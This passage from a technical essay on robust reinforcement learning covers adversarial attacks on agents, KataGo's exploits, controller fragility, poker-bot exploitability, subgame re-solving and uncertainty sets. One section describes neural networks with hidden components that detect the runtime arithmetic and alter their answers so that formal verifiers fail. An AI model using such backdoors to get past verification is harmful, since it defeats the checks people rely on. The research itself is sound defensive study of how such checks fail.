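| Ball, circling | 0.82 | 8.58 | 25.32 |
| Ball, running | 0.00 | 4.58 | 29.32 |
| Car, circling | 3.70 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Car, running | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The cost rises sharply for the ball, though its results vary widely between runs, and hardly changes for the car. The coupling may not explain the whole increase. The coupled attacker also tries to lower the agent's reward, which the other attacker does not, and the limit on change in this version grows at every step, so it has no effect once it exceeds twice the budget. The ball's extra cost is still a solution error, because any attacker within the budget belongs to U, whatever makes it effective.

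Xu and colleagues' own method, TCRL, kept the cost below 4 in all four tasks. It also earned more reward under the coupled attack than with no attack, which they attribute to its cautious training, but a weak attack could also explain it. The attacker tries to minimize the reward minus a fraction of the cost. For the running ball, the reward rose from 1,032 to 1,155 while the cost rose only from 0 to 1.56, so the attacker would have done better by leaving the observations alone. The attack therefore wasn't the worst case, and TCRL's results under it don't establish a lower bound on its performance.

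The subset argument also does not extend a guarantee to a larger set. An agent trained only against slowly changing disturbances, as in the time-constrained models of Zouitine and colleagues, has no guarantee against abrupt ones. If an abrupt disturbance makes the agent fail, the failure is a model error, because the uncertainty set did not include such disturbances.

### When the running policy is not the analyzed one

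Wang and colleagues introduced a small implementation error themselves. To block the passing attack, they added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The patched program beat the passing adversary in all 1,000 test games. But Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The patched version had to place a stone, and White could then capture its stones and win by 25.5.

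Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original. Restoring the original policy removed the failure, and this test is a simple way to recognize an implementation error.

Control engineers argued about a subtler version in the 1990s. A feedback controller measures what a physical system (the plant) is doing and computes a correction from a formula with fixed coefficients. Robust control methods choose the formula so that the plant stays stable even if it differs somewhat from its model, but they assume that the controller's own coefficients are exact. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples of controllers, designed by standard optimal and robust methods, that became unstable after "vanishingly small perturbations" of those coefficients.

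P. M. Mäkilä objected the following year, in an exchange published as Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"*. Mäkilä argued that the problem was already well known, that it came from badly chosen examples, and that engineers could fix it by changing either what they optimized or how they built the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all three claims.

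Nine years later, Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, measured the examples again. The most extreme was an electromagnetic suspension controller that had seemed to tolerate changes of only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent in its coefficients. They showed that this number came from the way Keel and Bhattacharyya had measured the tolerance. The controller has 14 coefficients, ranging in size from about 1,500 to almost 10¹⁸. The smallest destabilizing change has a total size of about 1,180, which is minute next to the largest coefficient, but nearly all of it falls on the smallest coefficient, where it amounts to 80%. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage, the system stayed stable up to 6.58%.

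In another example, correcting the calculation of the controller's coefficients removed only some of the fragility, raising the change it tolerated from 0.04% to 0.14%. The designers wanted the system to stay stable if the gain, the strength of the feedback, rose by a factor of up to 3.5. The optimization achieved this by giving up almost all protection against a drop in gain, so a drop of 0.35% was enough to destabilize the system.

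This resembles the robot that avoided the ramp and depended on the door. When Moreira and Basilio required protection in both directions, the new controller tolerated changes of 14.2% in its coefficients, but in exchange the gain could rise only about 1.5 times.

Mäkilä was right that a better objective removes much of the problem, and these examples don't show that robust design makes controllers fragile in general. But a weaker form of Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning still holds, because a proof that covers errors in the plant doesn't cover errors in the controller. Engineers have to check those separately.

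### Proofs about networks, and the computers that run them

A neural-network policy also has coefficients, often millions of them, and a computer rounds the result of almost every calculation it does with them. The clearest evidence that rounding can break a proof comes from image classifiers, where programs called verifiers try to prove that changing each pixel by at most ε will not change the network's answer. The proofs usually treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits.

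Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which the running network violates the verifier's proof. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the most dangerous permitted change. Next they added random adjustments, each at most 0.0000002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, until the running network gave a different answer. They tried this on 64 images with five standard ways of doing the network's calculations, for 320 cases in all.

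They found counterexamples in 82 of those cases, although the verifier had certified in each that no such image existed. The fastest of the five methods, which rounds less accurately than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so 82 out of 320 can't be used to estimate how often this would happen by chance, but it does show that the certificates were false. The source of the error is unclear because the verifier also uses floating-point arithmetic. The verifier may have miscalculated the worst case, which would be a solution error, or the running network may have behaved differently from the one it analyzed.

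Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly can be wrong about the network that actually runs. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the steps. For instance, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0 when computed from left to right, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics chips often do such steps in an order that changes from run to run. Even a verifier that used perfect arithmetic would be analyzing a network that no computer runs.

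They also showed that someone could exploit this deliberately. They built networks with a hidden component that detects the order or precision of the calculations and changes the network's answers in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' deployed behavior. They say Jia and Rinard's attack works only when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision, while their own attack doesn't require this difference. An attacker needs to know a good deal about the computer that will run the network.

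Jia and Rinard warn that proving slightly more than necessary, for example verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because nobody has bounded the rounding error that the extra margin is supposed to absorb. A verifier can include the rounding of one particular implementation in its proof, but the proof may fail if someone switches to a faster algorithm or a less precise chip. It is cleaner to restrict the network to a coarse grid of values, so that the computer can round away small errors and get exactly the result that the verifier analyzed.

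### Why the kind of failure matters

More training can fix a solution error, because whatever beat the agent is in U, so a simulator of U can reproduce it. This may take a great deal of computing, as KataGo shows. Engineers can fix an implementation error by testing the finished system instead of the design, allowing for errors in the controller's coefficients, or using arithmetic that matches the proof.

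Neither more training nor perfect arithmetic corrects a model error. If the simulator has no door, the robot will never meet a shut one in training, however long it trains. Fixing the other errors can even make the robot perform worse. When the fire door is shut half the time, a robot that takes the ramp because its training stopped too early, or because its programmer swapped the route numbers, does better than a perfectly trained robot that takes the corridor.

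## Poker programs that solved a simplified game

The fire door example was hypothetical, but in poker, researchers have measured how much a program loses when its model is wrong. They computed how well a program plays in the game its designers modeled, then let an opponent make bets the designers had left out.

The game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up as the hand goes on. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand and the chips already bet), call (match the opponent's bet), check (call when there is nothing to match) or raise by almost any amount, up to an "all-in" bet of all their remaining chips.

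Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. The players swap seats after every hand, so a player who always folds loses an average of 750 mbb, 1,000 in one seat and 500 in the other. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb sizable, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Swapping seats also makes the value of the game 0, so a strategy's exploitability is what the best possible opponent would win from it.

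### Abstraction and translation

This game has a minimax strategy, but nobody can compute it directly because the game has more than 10^160 decision points. For almost twenty years, the standard approach was to solve a smaller game, called an abstraction.

Designers first use an algorithm to group hands that have similar strength and similar chances of improving. The program plays every hand in a group the same way. Next, the designers keep only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot (the chips already bet). A common set of actions is fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and go all-in. These simplifications leave about 10^14 situations.

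A method called counterfactual regret minimization can solve a game of that size. The program plays both sides repeatedly. At each decision, it keeps a running total of how much more each alternative would have earned, and it shifts probability toward the alternatives with the largest totals. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies it plays approaches a minimax strategy.

During a real hand, the program looks up the cluster that contains its cards and the modeled betting sequence that most resembles the real one, then chooses an action using the probabilities stored for that combination. Matching a real bet to a modeled one is called translation. Schmid (2021) gives an example in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* of a 12,000-chip bet when the closest modeled bets are 10,000 and 15,000. Hard translation always picks one of the two, while soft translation blends the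 program's responses to both.

A small case shows how an opponent can profit from this. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips in the last round, and the program models only a check and a bet of 100. Against a bet of 100 it calls half the time. A bluff with a hopeless hand then wins 100 chips half the time and loses 100 the other half, so bluffing gains nothing. Now the opponent bluffs with 60 chips instead. The nearest modeled bet is 100, so the program still calls only half the time, and the bluff earns

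½ × 100 − ½ × 60 = 20 chips

on average. The program would have to call 62.5% of the time to remove this profit. Its solution to the small game can be perfect and the opponent can still collect 20 chips with every hopeless hand, because the small game contains no bet of 60.

### Local best response

Finding the best possible opponent is also too hard in the full game. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) designed a substitute that needs less computation, called local best response (LBR). LBR has no access to the program's cards, but it can look up the probability that the program would take each action with each possible hand.

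LBR begins by treating all the hands the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of every hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then compares its own options on the assumption that nobody bets again after this one. Folding counts as 0. If the pot holds S chips, calling costs c, and LBR's chance of winning is w, then calling is worth

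wS − (1 − w)c

Raising by a further a chips is worth

fS + (1 − f)[w′(S + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)]

where f is the probability that the program folds to the raise, and w′ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands with which the program stays in. For the 60-chip bluff, S = 100, c = 0, a = 60, f = ½ and w′ = 0, which gives 20 again. LBR takes the option with the highest value, and its average winnings over many hands are the result of the test.

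This result is a lower bound on exploitability because LBR plays legal poker. The best possible opponent could copy LBR, so that opponent wins at least as much on average. LBR's crude assumption about future betting can lower its winnings but can't make the bound invalid.

The bound can be loose, however. Lisý and Bowling tried LBR on a program that always calls. The best opponent waits until all the cards are out, goes all-in when it is more likely than not to win, and earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR earned only 34, because it went all-in as soon as its chances passed one half. When they made it call through the first two rounds, it earned 49. A high LBR score therefore proves that a program is weak, but a program with a low score may be weak too.

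### What each simplification cost

One of the programs they tested, a "full-card" bot, used no card abstraction. It distinguished every hand but modeled only the four actions in the menu above. It played with starting stacks of 100 big blinds, half the usual amount. Even so, Moravčík and colleagues report that its strategy filled almost 2 terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to compute.

Against opponents who used only those four actions, the bot was exploitable for 90 mbb. This figure comes from a true best response, which can be computed in the smaller game. Lisý and Bowling then let LBR choose among 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, with hard translation mapping each to a modeled bet. The bot lost 2,403 mbb, more than three times what it would have lost by folding every hand. With soft translation it lost 1,981 mbb. LBR still won 1,849 mbb against hard translation when its bets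 were limited to the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

The bot's exploitability rose more than 26-fold when the opponent could use other bets. The real increase is probably larger, since 90 mbb is exact and 2,403 mbb is only a lower bound. LBR is especially poor at measuring this bot's exploitability. When restricted to the four modeled actions, LBR lost 536 mbb, while a perfect opponent would have won 90.

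The other four programs came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and grouped cards into clusters. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in 2016, and the University of Alberta had entered the two versions of Hyperborean in earlier years. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb when it called through the first two rounds and could bet in the last two:

| Program | Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | 56 bet sizes |
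|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full-card bot | −536 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb in at least one test, and most of that loss didn't require unmodeled bets. Lisý and Bowling knew exactly which bets the Hyperboreans modeled. Using only those bets, LBR won 4,743 mbb from the 2013 version and 4,789 from the 2014 version. Adding unmodeled bets slightly increased its winnings against the 2013 version but not against the 2014 version. Lisý and Bowling didn't know exactly which bets Slumbot and Act1 modeled, but such programs almost always model the four basic actions. Using only those actions, LBR won 4,020 from Slumbot and 2,597 from Act1. Some of Act1's further loss may come from translation.

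So clustering the cards caused most of the competition programs' losses, and the missing bet sizes caused nearly all of the full-card bot's. The competition programs' models included every bet, and Lisý and Bowling note that recent programs had come close to solving their abstract games. But in those games the opponent, like the program, knows only which cluster its hand belongs to, whereas a real opponent sees the cards and can play two hands from the same cluster differently. Leaving out this information is a model error, just as leaving out bet sizes is.

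A program has limited memory, so the more hands it distinguishes, the fewer bets it can consider. One that distinguishes every hand has room for only a few bets. Lisý and Bowling concluded that getting close to a minimax strategy in the full game would take a "substantial paradigm shift".

Competition results had given little sign of the problem. Slumbot and Act1 finished within a few mbb of each other in 2016, with Slumbot ahead, although LBR's best result against Act1 was about 700 mbb lower than its best against Slumbot. Most of their opponents were programs built in much the same way, which didn't search for these weaknesses.

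### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Within months, DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, and Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, were avoiding translation by computing a new answer when the opponent made an unmodeled bet.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes the method behind Libratus. The program starts with a solved abstraction, called the blueprint. When the opponent makes an unmodeled bet, the program builds a new game that starts right after that bet, with the actual number of chips in the pot, and solves it while the opponent waits. It repeats this for each later unmodeled bet. Libratus played the first two rounds from its blueprint and re-solved from the third round onward.

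DeepStack re-solves before each action rather than storing a complete strategy. Between decisions, it keeps only two lists. One gives the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it has played so far. The other gives, for each hand the opponent could hold, a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with it. Neither list depends on the size of the opponent's last bet, so DeepStack doesn't have to translate that bet. To save time, it usually looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses a neural network to estimate what happens after that. A decision takes about three seconds on average.

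The second list is needed because solving the rest of a hand in isolation can produce a strategy that the opponent can easily exploit. Schmid shows this with rock-paper-scissors, where one player has secretly chosen a shape and the other re-solves the rest of the game. If the second player assumes that the first chose each shape a third of the time, every reply averages 0, so "always rock" counts as a solution. But a first player who expects this will choose paper every time and win. Re-solving is called unsafe when it assumes that the opponent's earlier play is fixed.

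Safe re-solving gives the opponent an extra option in the new game. With each hidden hand, the opponent can play on, or stop and collect what that hand would have earned against the old strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the old strategy plays each shape a third of the time, so every shape earns 0 against it on average. If the new strategy were "always rock", an opponent holding paper would play on and win 1. Only playing each shape a third of the time prevents the opponent from averaging more than 0 with any shape, so re-solving now gives the right answer.

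In a two-player zero-sum game, safe re-solving guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm compared safe and unsafe re-solving in a smaller poker game with two betting rounds. In one version, the blueprint was exploitable for 41 mbb. Safe re-solving reduced this to 23, while unsafe re-solving raised it to 397. With a much coarser blueprint, however, unsafe re-solving cut exploitability from 284 to 66, while safe re-solving cut it only to 180.

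The guarantee is only relative to the blueprint, so a program with a bad blueprint may stay bad. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, give an example of a blueprint that forfeits half the time, although forfeiting is always the worst choice. Safe re-solving can return this blueprint unchanged. A re-solved game usually has many solutions that look equally good, and Kubíček and his colleagues found that choosing among them more carefully can reduce exploitability in the full game by more than half.

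### What remains of the guarantee for an unmodeled bet

An unmodeled bet is also a problem because the blueprint has no reply to it, and therefore no value for what the opponent would earn by making it. Brown and Sandholm could have used translation to supply a reply, but that would have been slow and would have set a low standard. Instead, they relaxed the safety guarantee and used an estimate of what the opponent could earn by sticking to modeled bets. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) describes the aim as leaving the opponent no better off for having made the unmodeled bet.

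Safety now depends on the estimates. For one version of the method, Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is off by more than Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level that changing the re-solved parts could achieve. Someone still has to justify a value for Δ, as with the distance ε in the simulation lemma.

They also measured exploitability directly, again in the two-round game. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, while the program modeled only 0.5 and 1. The program was exploitable for 1,465 mbb with translation and for 119 to 150 mbb with five versions of re-solving. Re-solving therefore removed about 90% of the exploitability in a test where the unmodeled bet lay between two modeled ones.

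Nobody has measured the exploitability of DeepStack or Libratus in the full game. Moravčík and colleagues did prove a limit for DeepStack's method. If its neural network's estimates are off by less than ε, and it runs T rounds of regret minimization for each decision, then its exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the proof requires DeepStack to consider every legal bet when it looks ahead, and to play at human speed it considers only a few. Moravčík and colleagues say plainly that this shortcut voids the guarantee. DeepStack starts from the real pot, but it still plans as if all later bets will come from a short menu.

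Researchers have only indirect evidence of how exploitable these programs are. LBR lost at least 350 mbb to DeepStack in every setting tested. DeepStack also beat a group of 33 professionals by 486 mbb over about 45,000 hands, and Libratus beat four leading specialists by 147 mbb over 120,000 hands. DeepStack did much better against LBR than programs that lost thousands of mbb to it, but this doesn't show that DeepStack's exploitability is close to 0. LBR also lost to the full-card bot within its own menu, even though that bot was exploitable for 90 mbb.

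Later results give more reason not to read too much into LBR losing to a program. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, includes one trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no re-solving and no proof. LBR also lost to that program, by 336 mbb. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes training an agent as the opponent instead of using LBR. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness the same way.

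Direct matches are no better as a measure. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) reports that a rebuilt version of DeepStack lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb, even though LBR had taken about 4,000 from Slumbot. The paper's improved version, which modeled more bet sizes among other changes, beat Slumbot by 176.

### Outside the two-player game

Even if a program played a perfect minimax strategy for every legal bet, its guarantee would cover only what the rules of the two-player game describe.

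Players cannot collude under those rules, and *OpenHoldem* gives this as one reason researchers prefer the two-player version. A simpler game with three players shows what collusion can do. Each player shows heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If everyone tosses a fair coin, everyone averages 0, and no single player can do better by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players secretly agree to show the same side each time, the third, still tossing a fair coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average.

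Re-solving also loses its safety guarantee with more than two players. The two-player proof relies on the opponent's gain being the program's loss, but with three players, one opponent can also gain at the other's expense. Pluribus, which plays six-player poker, re-solves without a guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, gave the first conditional one. Their program computes a limit on how much re-solving could increase the most that any one player can gain by deviating, and it keeps the blueprint if the limit is too high. In tests on two tiny three-player poker games, unchecked re-solving increased this gain noticeably in 80% of cases in one game and 12% in the other, and the check caught all of them. But the check covers only one deviating player at a time, in a model where players act independently, so it doesn't cover two partners who share their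 cards.

The model also leaves out time, so an opponent in it sees the bet but not how long the program took to make it. DeepStack's median thinking time was 0.04 seconds before the first shared cards appeared, because it had often stored the answer to an early situation, and 5.9 seconds in the next round. This difference probably reveals little, because DeepStack simultaneously computes a strategy for every hand it could hold, and its speed shouldn't depend on the cards it has. A program that took longer on difficult hands would reveal something about its cards that its minimax calculation had treated as hidden.

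Finally, a minimax strategy in poker has to randomize, and its guarantee holds if the opponent knows the probabilities but not if the opponent knows the outcome. LBR stays within this limit because it has no access to the random draw that decides the program's action. Suppose the program in the earlier example tosses a virtual coin to decide whether to call a bet of 100. An opponent who can predict the coin will bluff only when the program is about to fold, so a bluff that used to break even wins 100 chips every time.

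Some newer methods depend on this secrecy even more. ReBeL, the program described in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), re-solves safely by stopping its calculation at a random point. The resulting strategy doesn't have to be safe, as long as the average over all possible stopping points is. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose minimax strategy plays rock 40% of the time, ReBeL may produce the strategy "always rock", as long as it does so in 40% of cases. In those cases, an opponent who knew where the calculation had stopped could win by playing paper.

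## Uncertainty sets chosen because they can be solved

Poker researchers left bets out of their models because no computer could solve the full game. Designers of robust agents face the same pressure when they choose the uncertainty set U. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers usually hand-pick a small ball around the nominal model, often giving it a particular structure so that a computer can solve the problem in reasonable time. Shi and colleagues chose the two distances they studied for defining the ball because they are "easy to implement, and already adopted by empirical RL". Those are sensible reasons for a theorist, but they have nothing to do with how a real robot differs from its simulator.

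The usual structure adds kernels to U that could never occur, which lowers the guaranteed value. The ball can leave out kernels that could occur, and then the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Why the worst case can be hard to find

For a general U, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this by adapting an argument from Joel Goh and coauthors that turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem into a question about returns. The problem is to decide whether a map of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. No known method solves this quickly for every large map.

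In the proof, each junction becomes a state. The agent has only one action, so it makes no decisions. It starts at its home junction and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there. U contains every kernel that moves the agent only along the streets and whose transition probabilities into each junction sum to 1. Nature chooses a kernel from U to keep the agent away from home.

With n junctions, the condition on incoming probability limits the average time between visits home to at most n steps. Varying the time between visits doesn't help nature, because with discounting an early visit adds more than a late one takes away. The lowest return nature could hope for therefore comes from bringing the agent home exactly every n steps:

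1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + … = 1/(1 − γⁿ)

Nature can do this only if the map contains a round trip through every junction. With four junctions and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.91 if such a trip exists and higher if it doesn't. A fast method for computing worst-case returns would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

The difficulty comes from the condition on incoming probability. If nature sends the agent from one junction to another with certainty, no other junction can send it there, so nature's choice at one state limits its choices at others. Realistic uncertainty often couples states too. For example, a robot heavier than modeled is heavier in every state. Grand-Clément shows that the problem can remain NP-hard even when every state shares a single unknown distribution over next states. These results concern whole families of problems, and the problem may still be easy to solve for a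 particular coupled set.

### Robust value iteration

Rectangular sets remove the coupling. In an sa-rectangular set, the next-state probabilities can vary independently for each state and action. In an s-rectangular set, they can vary independently for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The name comes from ordinary rectangles, where any permitted width can go with any permitted height. A set is s-rectangular if, for any two of its kernels, it also contains every kernel that follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest.

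For an sa-rectangular set, write U(s, a) for the permitted next-state distributions after action a in state s. Robust value iteration keeps an estimate v(s) of the guaranteed return from each state and repeatedly updates it:

v_{t+1}(s) = max over a of min over P(· | s, a) in U(s, a) of Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v_t(s′) ]

The calculation can start with v = 0 everywhere. For each state and action, the program finds the permitted distribution with the lowest expected reward plus discounted future value. The highest of these minimums across a state's actions becomes that state's new value. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes reduce it a hundredfold. If a pass changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), all the values are within ε of the right answer. The final policy takes the action with the highest minimum in each state.

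For an s-rectangular set, the program instead solves a small zero-sum game at each state. The agent chooses probabilities for its actions, nature chooses distributions for all the actions at once, and the best policy may have to randomize. If the set is also closed and convex (it contains every mixture of its members), no policy with memory can guarantee more. Without convexity, the method may find only the best policy that ignores the past. In the two-button example, where p can only be 0 or 1, the method would return the coin-tosser's 2.37, although a policy with memory can guarantee 4.29.

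This works because nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process when the agent's policy is fixed. The states are the same, nature's action in each state is a choice of next-state distributions, and its reward is the agent's loss. Rectangularity ensures that nature's choice in one state never restricts its choices in another, as an ordinary decision process requires.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a closed, convex uncertainty set is tractable only if it is s-rectangular. They call a set tractable if a recursion of this type, called a Bellman recursion, finds the worst-case return of every memoryless policy, whatever the rewards, discount factor and starting distribution.

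The recursion minimizes at each state separately and then combines the results. If U is not rectangular, some combination of permitted choices lies outside U. For some rewards, this combination is worse than every member of U, so the recursion gives a return that is too low.

This definition of "tractable" is narrower than the everyday one. The theorem rules out a Bellman recursion that works for all rewards. It does not rule out a different kind of fast algorithm, or a recursion that works for the designer's particular rewards. In slides for a talk with the same title, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) listed gradient-based methods as a possible next step. But researchers mostly use rectangular sets, which requires enlarging any realistic set that links the uncertainty in different states.

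### What rectangularity adds

In a small example from Grand-Clément's notes, the loss from this enlargement is easy to calculate. Two states share one unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. We can picture the states as two market stalls with the same chance of rain, p.

At the ice-cream stall, selling earns 1 − p on average, and the only alternative loses 1, so the agent always sells. At the umbrella stall, the agent can stay closed and earn 0, or it can open and earn 2p − 1 on average. The agent starts at either stall with equal probability, and only the first reward counts (γ = 0). If it opens the umbrella stall with probability z, its expected return is

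½(1 − p) + ½z(2p − 1)

With z = ½, this equals ¼ for every p. The umbrellas lose in dry weather exactly what the ice cream gains, and the opposite happens in wet weather. Any other z gives less than ¼ either when rain is certain or when it is impossible, so ¼ is the highest value that can be guaranteed.

The set becomes rectangular if we let nature choose a separate p for each stall. Nature then chooses rain for the ice cream stall and sun for the umbrella stall. Opening the umbrella stall half the time now has a worst-case return of −¼, so the agent's best choice is to keep it closed, and the guaranteed value falls to 0.

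A guarantee of 0 is still valid under a single sky, but the agent has closed the umbrella stall because of it. The agent now earns ½(1 − p), which is 0 when rain is certain. It has given up a guaranteed ¼ to protect against weather that can't happen.

Grand-Clément uses the example to show that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. If the agent knows it will start at the umbrella stall, it should keep the stall closed, because there will be no ice cream to offset the loss. When the start is uncertain, it should open half the time. A Bellman recursion doesn't use the starting distribution, so it can't produce both answers.

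Zouitine and colleagues' pendulum, whose mass and rod length are uncertain, is a physical example. A real pendulum's mass may be unknown, but it stays the same throughout the swing. A rectangular set lets the mass at each step vary independently of its value at the previous step, so the worst case can be a pendulum that is heavy whenever the motor has to lift it and light whenever its weight would help.

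The adversary in the usual adversarial training loop has the same freedom, because it picks new parameters at every step, after the agent has acted. By a theorem in Grand-Clément's notes, such an adversary can do exactly as much damage to a policy that ignores the past as the worst fixed kernel in the smallest sa-rectangular set containing U. The loop therefore trains the agent against the rectangular set, even if the designers specified a coupled one.

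Non-rectangular sets also have a statistical advantage. Zouitine and colleagues note that, as data accumulate, the smallest confidence sets around the estimated kernel are ellipsoids. An estimate is unlikely to be wrong in the most harmful direction at every state at once, and an ellipsoid, unlike a rectangle, leaves out such extreme combinations. A rectangular set also needs a wide margin at each state. With independent data for 100 states, 95% confidence overall requires about 99.95% at each one.

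### What distance balls leave out

Designers usually build the set U(s, a) as a ball around the nominal distribution, which we can write P̂. Two common choices of distance are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence:

KL(P ‖ P̂) = Σ_{s′} P(s′) log[ P(s′) / P̂(s′) ]

χ²(P, P̂) = Σ_{s′} [ P(s′) − P̂(s′) ]² / P̂(s′)

Both formulas divide by P̂(s′), so both are infinite if P gives some probability to a next state that P̂ rules out. A ball of any finite radius therefore contains only distributions whose support lies within the nominal support.

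The extreme case is a deterministic transition, where P̂ gives a single next state probability 1. Any other distribution puts some probability on a state that P̂ rules out, so the ball contains only P̂. Physics simulators often produce such transitions, because the same push from the same position always leads to the same place. Running a robust algorithm on a KL ball of radius 100 around such a simulator would give the same policy as ordinary planning.

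The order of the arguments in the KL divergence determines whether the uncertainty set can include new states. With the reversed divergence, KL(P̂ ‖ P), a ball of radius 0.01 around a deterministic transition allows about 1% of the probability to move to any other state. But Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, and the earlier work they compare theirs with use KL(P ‖ P̂), which excludes new states.

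That version is convenient to compute. Suppose v gives the value of each next state. The lowest average of v over a KL ball of radius δ equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P̂[ exp(−v/λ) ] − λδ }

The program searches for a single number λ instead of a whole distribution. The only average in the expression is taken under the nominal model P̂, so the program can estimate the expression from samples of P̂. For the same reason, the value of a state with zero probability under P̂ never enters the calculation, and the result is the same however harmful that state is.

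Increasing the radius helps only up to a point. A distribution that puts all its probability on one next state s′ has a KL divergence of log(1/P̂(s′)) from the nominal one. Once the radius reaches this value for the least likely next state in the nominal support, the ball contains every distribution on that support, and a larger radius adds no more distributions. If that state has a nominal probability of 0.1, the limit is about 2.3. Wang and colleagues show that the problem then becomes "worst-path" reinforcement learning, where nature picks the worst next state with positive nominal probability.

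In practice P̂ is an estimate, and its support contains only what the team has observed. Suppose a part's true chance of breaking is 1 in 1,000 per use. The chance that 1,000 recorded uses include no break is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the estimated probability of a break is zero, and no KL ball around the estimate contains a distribution in which the part can break. In the worst-path case, Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is proportional to one over the smallest positive nominal probability, up to logarithmic factors, because the learner must see the rarest possible outcome at least once.

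### Five distances and one lost wheel

Other distances admit new states. Total variation is half the L1 distance and measures how much probability has to move. A contamination set with level δ contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − δ to the nominal distribution and weight δ to any distribution. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the probability moves. Its usual form is the smallest possible total of probability times distance traveled.

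To compare them, suppose a delivery robot driving across a floor really has a 1% chance of losing a wheel at this step. The list of states includes positions with three wheels, because without them no distance could give a set that contains the real transition. The table gives the smallest radius at which the set contains that transition. In the Wasserstein row, d is the distance the designers assigned between having four wheels and having three.

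| Set | Nominal model rules out losing a wheel | Nominal chance is 1 in 10,000 | Robot always ends up 10 cm to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Contamination | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| KL(P ‖ P̂) | No finite radius | 0.036 | No finite radius |
| Chi-squared | No finite radius | 0.98 | No finite radius |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 × d | 0.0099 × d | 0.1 m |

In the second column, the nominal probability is 0.0001 instead of 0, which reduces the KL divergence from infinity to 0.036. Chi-squared divergence still needs a radius of 0.98, because it squares the difference from the nominal probability and then divides by that small probability.

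The last column describes a damaged wheel that stays on and makes the robot pull to the left. The nominal model predicts one position with certainty, but the robot always reaches a slightly different one, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. A ball of that radius contains every possible transition, including one that moves the robot to another building. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 10 centimeters is enough to include the pull.

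But Wasserstein distance depends on d, and physics doesn't determine its value. The designers have to choose it before they know how the robot drives on three wheels. If they measure states in meters and treat a missing wheel as equivalent to a displacement of 1 meter, a radius of 0.1 covers a 10% chance of losing the wheel. If they set d at 100 meters, the same radius covers only a 0.1% chance.

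### New states without data

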